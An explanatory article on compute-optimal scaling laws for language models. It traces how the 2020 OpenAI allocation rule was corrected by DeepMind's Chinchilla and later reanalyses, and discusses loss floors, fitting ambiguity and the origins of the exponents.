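With a fixed amount of compute, a laboratory can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can process. Baidu's researchers had estimated the compute needed to reach a target accuracy, whereas Kaplan and colleagues looked for the model that would perform best for a given amount of compute. They concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model, and this advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that following it produced models several times too large for the compute used to train them.

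### From a target accuracy to a fixed budget

The clearest example of the older approach is Baidu's *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, by Joel Hestness, Newsha Ardalani and Gregory Diamos. For word prediction, they set a target of 2.48 nats per word, near an estimate of the entropy of English, when the best models were at 3.37. From Baidu's learning curve, they estimated that this would take 100 times as much text, or 77 billion words. They then used Baidu's curve of best model sizes to arrive at 23.8 billion parameters. They counted operations and estimated the training time only after that. One pass through the text would take about 84 years on a single accelerator similar to Nvidia's V100. Their step times and operation counts imply roughly 390 PF-days. Character prediction would take about 9,600 years.

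They spent the rest of the paper looking for ways to make such a run possible. For the word model, a network design that needed less computation and 1,024 accelerators in parallel would cut one pass through the data to 6.2 days. They did not consider whether a model of a different size could reach 2.48 nats with less computation. Baidu's curve gives the best model size for a given dataset, but that size need not be the one that reaches a given loss with the least computation.

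A closer precedent came in June 2019 from Aran Komatsuzaki, a mathematician at Georgia Tech. In *One Epoch Is All You Need*, Komatsuzaki (2019) observed that web text is cheap to collect and training is expensive. Yet laboratories trained on the same text many times. He counted 40 passes, or epochs, for Google's BERT and either 20 or 100 for OpenAI's GPT-2. He proposed collecting more text and training on it only once.

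In his main test, he trained a Transformer with 45 million parameters for 65,000 steps, making either ten passes over 45 million tokens or one pass over 450 million. Both runs used the same compute, but the single-pass run matched the other's best loss in 20,000 steps, a speedup of 3.3 times. When no text repeated, he saw no overfitting, and dropout only slowed training.

Training on each token once also simplifies the budget, because the dataset size then equals the number of tokens processed. Komatsuzaki could therefore hold parameters times tokens constant and look for the best ratio of tokens to parameters. He trained models with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters and compared their training curves at equal compute. The middle model overtook the small one after 12,000 steps, and the large model overtook the middle one at the compute the middle model uses in 84,000 steps. From these crossings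 he arrived at a rule of about five tokens per parameter for any budget. If the ratio is constant, model size and data must both grow as the square root of compute (C^0.5).

Three models are weak evidence for a general rule. The middle one was the best choice anywhere between 1.8 and 12.9 tokens per parameter, and five is just near the center of the range that suited all three. The crossings, where the best model changes, still support the exponent. From the first crossing to the second, compute grows sevenfold and model size grows from about 28 million parameters to 76 million, taking the geometric mean of the two models at each crossing. That gives an exponent of 0.50, though from only two points.

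Komatsuzaki pointed out that Baidu's 2017 study let compute grow with the dataset and did not examine this trade-off. Seven months later, Kaplan and colleagues cited his work and noted "some parallels" with their own findings on allocation, but their exponent was quite different from his.

### Deriving the 2020 answer

OpenAI's joint formula for N and D describes a model that can reread a limited dataset. For the budget question, Kaplan and colleagues used another formula, which assumes unlimited data and replaces D with the number of training steps S:

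L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S)^α_S

Here S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size. The fit gave α_N = 0.077, α_S = 0.76, N_c = 6.5 × 10^13 and S_c = 2,100. The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach if trained indefinitely, and the second is the excess that remains after S steps. A model with a billion parameters would converge to a loss of about 2.35 nats, and after 10,000 steps it would still be about 0.31 nats above that.

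Compute is C = 6NBS, where B is the batch size, so a budget of C pays for S = C/(6NB) steps. Substituting this into the formula gives

L = (N_c/N)^α_N + (6·B·S_c·N/C)^α_S

With C fixed, a larger N lowers the first term but raises the second, because the model gets fewer steps. The loss is lowest where these two effects cancel. Differentiating a power of N multiplies it by its exponent and divides it by N, so the condition is

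α_N × (first term) = α_S × (second term)

The excess should therefore be α_N/α_S, or about 10%, of the converged loss. This result doesn't depend on C. Whatever the budget, the best plan is to choose a model large enough that the compute runs out when its loss is still 10% above where it would eventually settle. (B is the critical batch size, which depends on the loss. At the minimum, a small change in N leaves the loss unchanged, so B stays the same and the condition still holds.)

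The growth rates follow from the same condition. Since the two terms keep a fixed ratio, each is proportional to the total loss. To lower the loss, N must grow as L^(−1/α_N), S as L^(−1/α_S), and B as L^(−1/α_B), where α_B is 0.21. Compute is proportional to the product of the three, so it grows as L raised to minus the sum

1/0.077 + 1/0.21 + 1/0.76 ≈ 13.0 + 4.8 + 1.3 = 19.1

Model size accounts for 13.0 of the 19.1, so N grows as C^0.68. Kaplan and colleagues predicted an exponent of 0.71 because they used a slightly higher overall compute exponent. They also measured it directly, by finding which model had the lowest loss at each level of C_min, and got 0.73. The table uses the measured exponents.

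| Quantity | Exponent | With 10 times the compute | With a billion times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.73 | 5.4 times | 3.7 million times |
| Data processed | 0.27 | 1.9 times | 270 times |
| Batch size | 0.24 | 1.7 times | 145 times |
| Training steps | 0.03 | 1.07 times | 1.9 times |

The amount of data processed is the product of the last two rows. Nearly all its growth comes from larger batches, which many chips can process in parallel, so even a much larger run would need few additional steps. Kaplan and colleagues thought the exponent for steps might really be zero.

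This differed greatly from normal practice. Researchers usually trained until the loss had almost stopped falling, which Kaplan's team took to mean about 2% above the converged value. By their formula, a model 2.7 times as large, stopped at 10% above its converged value, reaches the same loss in about an eighth of the steps and with 65% less compute.

A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The choice of size therefore doesn't have to be exact, but the exponent is hard to measure. Because loss changes so little near the ideal size, a small error in the loss can shift the apparent best size a lot. If the error is larger for small models than for large ones, it biases the estimated exponent.

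### Two laws that could not both continue

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own laws would eventually contradict each other. Under their overfitting rule, data should grow as N^0.74. Since N grows as C^0.73, data must grow as C^0.54. But in compute-efficient runs that read each token once, data grows only as about C^0.26. At some point, such runs would start to overfit even though they never repeated any text.

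The same conflict appears in the predicted losses. Under the law for D, the loss can fall only as about C^(−0.03) with so little data, whereas under the compute law it falls as C^(−0.050). The compute law's line starts higher but is steeper, so the two lines cross. Beyond the crossing, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the law for D allows with that amount of text.

The paper estimates that the crossing occurs near 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, but warns that every value except the loss could be off by a factor of ten either way. The warning was justified, because the paper gives two figures for the tokens an efficient run processes at 1 PF-day, 20 billion in its summary of the fits and 40 billion in the main text. The crossing is at about 11,000 PF-days using the lower figure and about 100,000 using the higher one.

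The researchers concluded that their laws must fail at or before this point. They also conjectured that this might be where a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in natural-language text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language per token, the irreducible error that their formulas left out. They argued that the crossing could be meaningful even if the loss began to level off earlier, because adding random characters to every passage would raise all the losses by the same amount without changing the compute at which the useful information ran out.

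A simpler explanation is that one of the exponents was wrong. The paper's two joint formulas imply different ways to divide a compute budget. If each token is read once, minimizing L(N, D) for a fixed product of N and D makes N grow as C^0.57, well below the exponent of 0.73 measured in the same study. The comparison isn't exact, since L(N, D) allows repeated passes over the data, but it suggests using more data.

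If model size and data both grew as C^0.5, the overfitting rule would require data to grow only as C^0.37, so a single-pass run would have more than enough. The two predicted losses would also fall at nearly the same rate. The crossing therefore reflects the allocation exponent more than a limit on how well language can be predicted. Chinchilla's formula has a floor of 1.69 nats, very close to the conjectured 1.7, but it was fitted to different text with different tokens, and a later refit raised the floor to 1.82.

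### Chinchilla's correction

DeepMind returned to the question with larger models and separately planned runs. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best allocation in three ways.

1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
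2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and spent each one on models of many sizes. Plotting the final loss against model size gave a valley for each budget, and they located the bottom by fitting a parabola. The exponent was 0.49.
3. They fitted the sum A/N^α + B/D^β + E to the final losses and minimized it for a fixed budget. The method is the same as for OpenAI's formula, and N comes out growing as C^(β/(α+β)). Their constants gave 0.46.

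With all three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much data. They agreed with OpenAI that training should stop before a large model reaches its lowest possible loss, but thought the model should process far more tokens first.

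The table compares OpenAI's published fits for training at the critical batch size with the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule of thumb from DeepMind's study.

| Compute | Parameters, 2020 rule | Tokens, 2020 rule | Parameters, 20-token rule | Tokens, 20-token rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 PF-day | 0.8 billion | 17 billion | 0.8 billion | 17 billion |
| 100 PF-days | 23 billion | 57 billion | 8.5 billion | 170 billion |
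| 6,700 PF-days | 480 billion | 180 billion | 69 billion | 1.4 trillion |

The rules agree almost exactly at 1 PF-day, which is within the range of OpenAI's experiments. The error came from extrapolating the 2020 rule's slope to larger budgets. At 6,700 PF-days, the compute DeepMind had spent on a model called Gopher, the recommended model sizes differ by a factor of seven. Laboratories hadn't followed the 2020 rule exactly (GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter), but they had mostly used extra compute to enlarge their models while keeping the training data at about 300 billion tokens.

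Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in only four of those subjects, and on four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests.

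This comparison involved only one pair of models, and they differed in more than allocation. Chinchilla was also trained with a better optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer. Its training data, four times as large as Gopher's, was more likely to contain some of the test material, so the team put less weight on its gains in language modelling. Still, Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly everything at a quarter of the size, which would be hard to explain if the 2020 rule were right.

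### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind mainly blamed OpenAI's learning-rate schedule. Most laboratories lower the learning rate gradually toward the end of a run, which reduces the loss. OpenAI set the schedule for a run of about 130 billion tokens and used losses from partway through, before the learning rate had come down. A run planned to end at that point would have done better, so the 2020 data understated what short runs could achieve. The DeepMind team thought this had distorted OpenAI's split of compute between model size and data. They also noted that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that DeepMind's results showed slight curvature over a wider range. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best model size.

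Pearce and Song looked instead at OpenAI's choice to count only the parameters outside the embedding tables. In a small model, those tables hold most of the parameters, so doubling the rest hardly changes the total. If the best total size grows as C^0.5, the number of parameters outside the embeddings must grow faster.

To see how much faster, they rewrote DeepMind's Chinchilla formula in terms of N instead of total parameters. They then calculated training curves for 20 imaginary models with between 790 and 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters, roughly OpenAI's range, and found the best size at each level of compute. The best size did not follow an exact power law, but fitting one gave an exponent of 0.74 with Chinchilla's published constants and 0.78 with corrected ones, close to OpenAI's 0.73.

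Pearce and Song then trained five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters each, including embeddings. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Both figures come from the same runs, so only the way they counted parameters can explain the difference. The simulation is weaker evidence because it applies Chinchilla's formula to models thousands of times smaller than any DeepMind trained.

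The most direct evidence comes from Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), who rebuilt OpenAI's experiment in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. They started with OpenAI's batch size and learning-rate schedule and corrected one thing at a time, completing more than 900 runs in total.

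| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's settings and way of counting | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Output layer's computation included | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimizer settings tuned for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The starting figure is higher than 0.73 because OpenAI's measurements gave 0.88 before the adjustment for batch size. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but kept OpenAI's counting and warmup, they got 0.72. OpenAI's adjustment had apparently lowered the figure about as much as proper tuning would have, and the rest of the error came from the counting and warmup.

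OpenAI's compute count left out the output layer, which accounted for about 10% of the computation in Porian's larger models and about 90% in the smallest.

Warmup is the opening stage of a training run, when the learning rate rises from zero to its full value. OpenAI used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. On a small budget, the ideal run would have ended before the warmup did. Small models had to process extra tokens to get past it, so a very small model trained on a lot of data looked like the best choice at low compute. As budgets grew, warmup mattered less and the apparent best model size rose quickly. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

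The fixed batch size caused a similar problem. With half a million tokens in each batch, the best runs on small budgets lasted only a few hundred steps, probably too few to train well. Smaller batches helped only after the researchers also changed how long the optimizer averages past gradients.

These faults affected small models most, and together they changed the slope of the line. In the reproduction of OpenAI's set-up, the best number of tokens per parameter on one dataset ranged from 8 to 1,536, depending on the compute budget. After all the corrections, it stayed between 14 and 16.

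DeepMind's explanation did not hold up well. Matching the decay to each run's length lowered the loss substantially but moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The final set-up used a constant learning rate, with losses measured partway through each run, and still gave equal growth in model size and data. Pearce and Song also got an exponent of 0.49 both with no decay and with separately planned schedules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still repeats the older account, attributing OpenAI's error to extrapolating from the early part of training runs, before the models had converged. That account is hard to reconcile with the constant-rate result.

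Researchers have not settled how much each cause contributed. In Pearce and Song's simulation, the counting alone explains essentially the whole gap between 0.5 and 0.73. Porian and colleagues started with a larger gap and found that the counting explains less than half of it, and warmup another 0.1. The different ranges of model sizes may account for some of this disagreement. The simulation includes models with fewer than a thousand non-embedding parameters, where leaving out the embeddings distorts the results most, while Porian and colleagues' smallest model had 5 million parameters.

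Porian and colleagues also help explain why OpenAI's law relating loss to compute looked so good even though the split of compute between model size and data was wrong. Long warmup and oversized batches made the loss of small models too high, while leaving the output layer out of the compute count made their compute too low. These two errors nearly cancelled, so the curve of lowest loss against compute from the original set-up almost coincides with the one from the fully tuned set-up.

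### An error in Chinchilla's own fit

Chinchilla's third method contained a mistake. Its published constants imply that a model with Chinchilla's compute budget should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind used 20, which the other two methods supported.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed 245 of DeepMind's runs from a published chart, because DeepMind had not released the data. They read each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's color. They then set aside five runs with unusually high losses and fitted DeepMind's formula to the other 240. The exponent for model size rose from 0.454 to 0.513, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters was about 20. With the five runs included, the ratio was about 26.

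They found two causes. DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The average was so small that the program stopped before finding the best constants, as one of DeepMind's lead researchers later confirmed. The paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Early stopping also explains why DeepMind reported a range of just 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

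The correction strengthened Chinchilla's main conclusion, since all three methods now agree. It also showed that the data only loosely determine the best ratio of tokens to parameters at larger scales. For a budget of 10^26 operations, the refit is compatible with anything from 4 tokens per parameter, for a model of about 2 trillion parameters, to 40, for a model of about 650 billion.

Other groups have reported different values. According to Porian and colleagues, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on a dataset that Porian's team also used, and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian's team got 0.52 on that dataset and suspected that DeepSeek had repeated some of the data. A study of the MiniCPM models favored many more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla did. Growing model size and data in equal proportion is a good approximation for the standard design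 and ordinary web text, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters is not always 20.

### Budgets that include running the model

Videau and colleagues raised the sum of the model-size and data terms in Chinchilla's formula to a power. A positive power doesn't move the sum's minimum, so the best model size still grows with compute as C^(β/(α+β)). The power affects allocation only indirectly, because fitting the new formula can give different values of α and β.

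A bigger change since 2022 is that laboratories now consider the cost of running a model as well as training it. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest training loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers now deliberately train small models well past that ratio because they are cheaper to run. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so the two use equal amounts once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in training.

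According to the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 35 billion parameters would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or roughly 104 per parameter, to match the loss of a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion. The smaller model would take 30% more compute to train but half as much to process each token afterward. Those savings would offset the extra training compute after the model had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for its users. Kaplan and colleagues had noted in a 2020 appendix that a model smaller than the compute-efficient size is useful when the compute needed to run it matters.

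## How wide a range the trends covered, and how far they held

OpenAI's rule for dividing a compute budget worked near the budgets OpenAI had tested but failed at budgets thousands of times larger. Any fitted curve can fail this way, so it matters how wide a range the original measurements covered.

### The ranges compared

Kaplan and colleagues give several figures for the range of their trends. They write in the abstract that some trends span more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and in the list of findings that some span more than six. Next to the formulas, they give eight orders for C_min, six for N and "over two" for D. The table compares these ranges with Baidu's. Its last column is calculated from each study's fitted exponent.

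| Study and input | Range | Largest ÷ smallest | Error falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, data for word models | 0.1% to 40% of the dataset | 400 | 1.5 |
| Baidu, data for character models | 0.01% to 4% of the dataset | 400 | 1.8 |
| Baidu, data for image models | 25 to 800 pictures per class | 32 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI, data | 22 million to 23 billion tokens | about 1,000 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI, model size | 768 to 1.5 billion parameters | about 2 million | 3.0 |
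| OpenAI, compute (C_min) | eight orders of magnitude | 100 million | 2.5 |

OpenAI's range for data was only slightly wider than Baidu's. It ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which is three orders of magnitude. OpenAI claimed "over two", which may reflect the poor fit at the smallest dataset. The image row leaves out the smallest datasets, where Hestness and colleagues found that their models did no better than chance.

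OpenAI's 2020 work went further than Baidu's on model size and compute. Baidu's team had also trained models of very different sizes, from 89,000 to 121 million parameters for images and from 300,000 to 193 million for one speech system. But they used those models to find the best size for each dataset and did not fit a law relating error to size.

OpenAI's laws for model size and compute describe largely the same runs, so the eight orders of magnitude in compute are less independent of the six in model size than they appear. Compute is 6NBS, where N is model size, B is batch size and S is the number of training steps. B hardly varied, so the range in compute came from varying N and from reading the loss at different steps. The batch-size correction then widened that range roughly tenfold, because it reduces compute far more at high losses than at low ones.

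The law for N was also fitted to a slightly narrower range than the table suggests. Kaplan and colleagues left out very small models with a single layer and the largest models, which had not finished converging. They reported that including these models changed the fit only marginally.

### What a long range can show

Over a short range, a shallow power law is hard to tell from other curves. Between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, the loss predicted by the 2020 law for N falls from 3.37 to 2.38 nats, and a logarithmic curve through the same two endpoints stays within about 0.04 nats of it. When OpenAI's researchers trained one small model repeatedly, the results varied by about 0.05, so experiments over those two orders of magnitude could hardly have distinguished the two curves. Extended down to 1,000 parameters, the logarithm gives 5.4 nats and the power law 6.8, a gap much larger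 than the variation between runs.

The size of the drop in error, shown in the last column of the table, also matters, because a steep curve shows its shape over a narrower range of data than a shallow one. Baidu's image error fell nearly threefold over a 32-fold range of data. The loss of its word models fell by only a third over a 400-fold range, so more kinds of curve could fit those results.

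A long range also lets researchers fit a curve to the small models and check it against the large ones. This is a harder test than fitting all the points at once, because a flexible curve can match the points it was fitted to even if it predicts others poorly.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* compares power laws with exponential curves, giving both a floor. For small Transformers trained on ordinary text, the exponential's mean squared error was about 11 times the power law's when model size varied and about 53 times when data varied. But an exponential is easy to beat because it drops quickly and then goes flat. It is harder to determine whether a power law has a floor.

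### What happens without a floor

Baidu's sketch of a learning curve had three parts: a region of guessing, a power law, and a floor of irreducible error. OpenAI's laws included only the power law, though the researchers knew it could not continue forever.

Leaving out the floor also distorts the exponent. Suppose the true curve is

L = E + A·x^(−a)

where E is the floor. On logarithmic axes, the slope at any point is then

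apparent exponent = a × (L − E) / L

If the loss has a floor of 1.7 nats, the apparent exponent is half the true one at a loss of 3.4 and a quarter of it at 2.27. A fit with no floor therefore gives an exponent that is too small, and its value depends on which part of the curve the researchers measured. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* demonstrates this on six models from Pythia, a public family of language models. Omitting the floor nearly halved the exponent for model size and made the fit's squared error almost ten times as large.

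By the same formula, the line should bend, getting shallower as the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end over six orders of magnitude. Their way of counting parameters may have helped to hide it. The same 2026 paper refits Chinchilla's formula, with a floor of 1.82 and an exponent of 0.35 for model size. Applying it to four Transformers with N of 768, 0.39 million, 85 million and 1.47 billion, and assuming unlimited data, gives these apparent exponents between neighbouring models:

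| Interval, by N | Counting all parameters | Leaving out embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 768 to 0.39 million | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.39 to 85 million | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 85 million to 1.47 billion | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The models lie on an obvious curve when their parameter counts include embeddings, but close to a straight line, with a slope near OpenAI's 0.076, when embeddings are left out. The calculation extends Chinchilla's formula to different text and to models far smaller than any DeepMind trained, so it shows only that a curve with a floor could have looked straight to OpenAI.

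### GPT-3 and Gopher

The first big test of the trends came within months, in OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. The paper describes eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens, partly to check whether loss would keep falling as a power law. Training the largest took about 3,600 PF-days of compute by the 6ND formula, about 260 times as much as a full run of the largest model in the scaling study. The paper reports that the compute trend continued for two more orders of magnitude with "only small deviations from the predicted curve".

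As a rough check, the constants in the 2020 law for C_min, which is adjusted for batch size, give a loss of 1.76 nats at GPT-3's compute. The line later fitted to the GPT-3 models, which Henighan and colleagues list with an exponent of 0.048, gives 1.73. The unadjusted 2020 line, with an exponent of 0.057, would have given 1.61. The batch-size correction therefore made the forecast much better, though it had looked like a minor refinement.

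Some of that accuracy was probably luck. GPT-3's training text was a new mixture, with 60% of the weight on filtered web pages from Common Crawl and only 22% on the collection used in the scaling study. The models also had twice the context length and used a partly different form of attention. Any of these changes could have moved the line. The result is still good evidence that the trend held over a large jump in scale, and it's the strongest support the 2020 compute law received. It does not show that 1.73 nats was the best result possible with that much compute, since DeepMind later got better models from the same compute by using more data.

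DeepMind's own extrapolation was less accurate. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, plots loss against non-embedding parameters on several collections of text. Models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters fell roughly on a straight line, but Gopher, with 280 billion, was noticeably off it. The trend seemed to hold for a collection of books but was far off for a set of summaries. DeepMind's researchers suggested that either Gopher was under-trained or the power law breaks down at that scale.

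Under-training is the better explanation, because the law for N assumes ample data. Under OpenAI's overfitting rule, a model with 7.1 billion parameters needs about 100 billion tokens, and one the size of Gopher needs about 1.5 trillion, five times what Gopher had. Chinchilla's success the following year also supports this explanation. GPT-3 had too little data by this rule as well, but its researchers were testing the compute law, which doesn't require training to convergence.

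### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Heewoo Jun, a co-author of Baidu's 2017 study, took the laws beyond language. They trained Transformers to predict images pixel by pixel, compressed video, images paired with captions, and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems. They also restored the missing term:

L(x) = L_∞ + (x₀/x)^α

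| Data | Floor from the size fit, in nats per token | Exponent for model size | Exponent for compute | Best model size grows as compute to the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 3.12 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
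| Language | none | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.73 |

Language is the exception. Even with GPT-3's results, Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of the floor for language, so they kept the old formula, which has no floor. The exponents for language are therefore not comparable with the others in the table. The captions had no fitted floor either.

The researchers interpreted the floor as the entropy of the data, meaning the loss that would remain even if a model's probabilities matched the true ones. The rest of the loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For 8×8 images, they put the floor at about 602 nats per image and found that models with a billion parameters came within a few nats of it, so they concluded that these models were nearly perfect. Perfection was far out of reach for 32×32 images, since their fit implied that getting within 1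 nat of the floor would take 2.7 × 10^26 PF-days of compute.

A fitted floor may differ from the data's true entropy. For 8×8 images, the data trend gave a floor of 599 nats and the compute trend gave 602. The difference is only about half a percent, but it is roughly as large as the few nats that supposedly remained to be learned. In mathematics, each question has one correct answer, so the entropy should be zero, yet the fits for the harder problems gave floors of 0.28 and 0.14. A fitted floor can include whatever a particular set-up fails to learn, as well as true unpredictability.

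Larger models can keep becoming more useful even when their loss is near its floor. Henighan and colleagues adapted their 32×32 image models to classify photographs. The classification error kept falling as a power law in model size, even after the loss on predicting pixels had begun to level off.

At the small end, models with about 10,000 parameters also did worse than the trend on video and larger images, possibly because they had to handle three or four thousand tokens of context. Image and mathematics models did best with a ratio of width to depth of about 5, at least ten times smaller than the best ratio for language models.

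### Breadth against length

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found the same kind of curve in four domains, with exponents that differed several-fold, but over ranges too short to rule out every alternative. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI followed their trends over a much wider range, but for one kind of model trained on one collection of web text. They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other text, where the loss stayed higher by a roughly constant amount as the models improved. They wrote that they did not know which of their results depended on language and which were universal.

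Finding power laws in many settings is better evidence that they are common, but to judge whether a particular one can be extrapolated, it is more useful to know how long a range it has held over. Henighan and colleagues provided some evidence of both kinds, and their study made the general form much more credible.

"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" reported that the best model size grew as roughly the 0.7 power of compute in every domain. The researchers were surprised by this and took it as support for using most of any increase in compute for larger models. For language, that exponent was too high. Repeating an experiment on new data doesn't expose a mistake in the method if the method stays the same, and the researchers had not corrected for batch size in the new domains. The corrections for language do not show whether the figures for images and video were too high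 for similar reasons.

### How much the fitting method decides

Restoring the floor makes the curve more realistic but harder to fit. Videau and colleagues point out that the floor is difficult to estimate because the other constants can shift to compensate. A slightly higher floor with a steeper exponent can match the same measurements almost as well as a lower floor with a shallower one. The two curves separate only at the larger scales that the fit is meant to forecast.

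Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far apart curves fitted to the same training runs can be. They took four published sets of runs, including Chinchilla's and some from Meta's Llama 3, and fitted the loss as the usual sum of a model-size term, a data term and a floor. The standard method starts a search from each point on a grid of possible constants and keeps the best result. With a grid of 3,125 starting points, they then looked for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss that differed by a factor of 14 on one set of runs and 146 on another.

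Part of this comes from poor searches for the best constants. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, and a finer grid of starting points did not always help. On the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points did better than 3,125. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore wrote an algorithm that can guarantee a nearly optimal fit. It divides the space of possible constants into boxes. They rewrote the formula so that raising any constant raises every predicted loss, so two opposite corners of a box give the lowest and highest predictions inside it. If even the most favourable predictions in that range fit worse than the best curve found so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test on each part.

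Searching more thoroughly for the best fit doesn't remove the ambiguity. On an artificial dataset, two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the optimum still differed 75-fold in the compute they implied. The curves are so flat at large scales that a small difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute, so these disagreements would look smaller if measured in nats of loss. But laboratories buy compute, so the difference in compute is often the one that matters to them.

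A formula without a floor avoids this ambiguity, but it is wrong, and its exponent still depends on the data used to fit it. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted law for compute varies with the range of compute and the training curves that researchers include.

In a survey of 51 papers, Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a scaling law can be extrapolated. The typical study provided little basis for extrapolation. Most of those that reported the number of data points behind each law had fewer than 50, and only 13 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Only 28 described how they had fitted their curves. OpenAI did accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss, so long extrapolations can evidently work when a laboratory keeps its training method consistent. But a good fit to small models does not guarantee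 that the trend will hold for larger ones.

### Whether the exponents are universal

Baidu's team found that the exponent depended on the task and thought it probably reflected the problem or the data. Many later theories give a similar explanation. In the usual version, some facts and patterns are common and others rare, with frequencies that follow a power law. A model learns the common ones first, and the exponent of its loss curve comes from the power law in the data.

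*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to text. Seeing more of the preceding tokens makes the next one easier to predict, and the paper assumes that the remaining uncertainty falls toward its limit as a power law in the number of tokens seen. It then works out how the loss changes as a model becomes able to use longer contexts. Liu and Gore report that the resulting exponent for data is 0.14 to 0.19.

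Liu and Gore argue that the exponents are fixed and that data and architecture change only the coefficients. Their formula has terms for width, depth and limited training, and the training term falls as the inverse cube root of training time. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as the cube root of model size N, so the loss above the floor falls as N^(−1/3). When a compute budget C is divided optimally between model size and data, both grow as C^(1/2), so the loss above the floor falls as C^(−1/6).

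OpenAI's measured exponent of 0.050 is much smaller than the theory's 1/6, but it does not refute the theory, because the two are compatible where 30% of the loss lies above the floor. Liu and Gore's formula, with its exponents fixed, also fits the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer models well, but a good fit is weak evidence when many other exponents can fit nearly as well. Liu and Gore have stronger evidence from four Pythia models, where they let the exponent for training time vary and got values between 0.31 and 0.37.

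*On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that the loss of two-layer Transformers fell as a power law even when they were trained on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points, where neither the walks nor the network contained a power law. Power laws in the data are therefore not necessary for the loss to follow one. The paper also reports training on increasingly realistic imitations of English. The exponent for model size was 0.98 for text generated from the frequencies of word-piece pairs, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer Transformer, and 0.50 for text generated by a two-layer Transformer. The exponent for data stayed close to 0.5 throughout.

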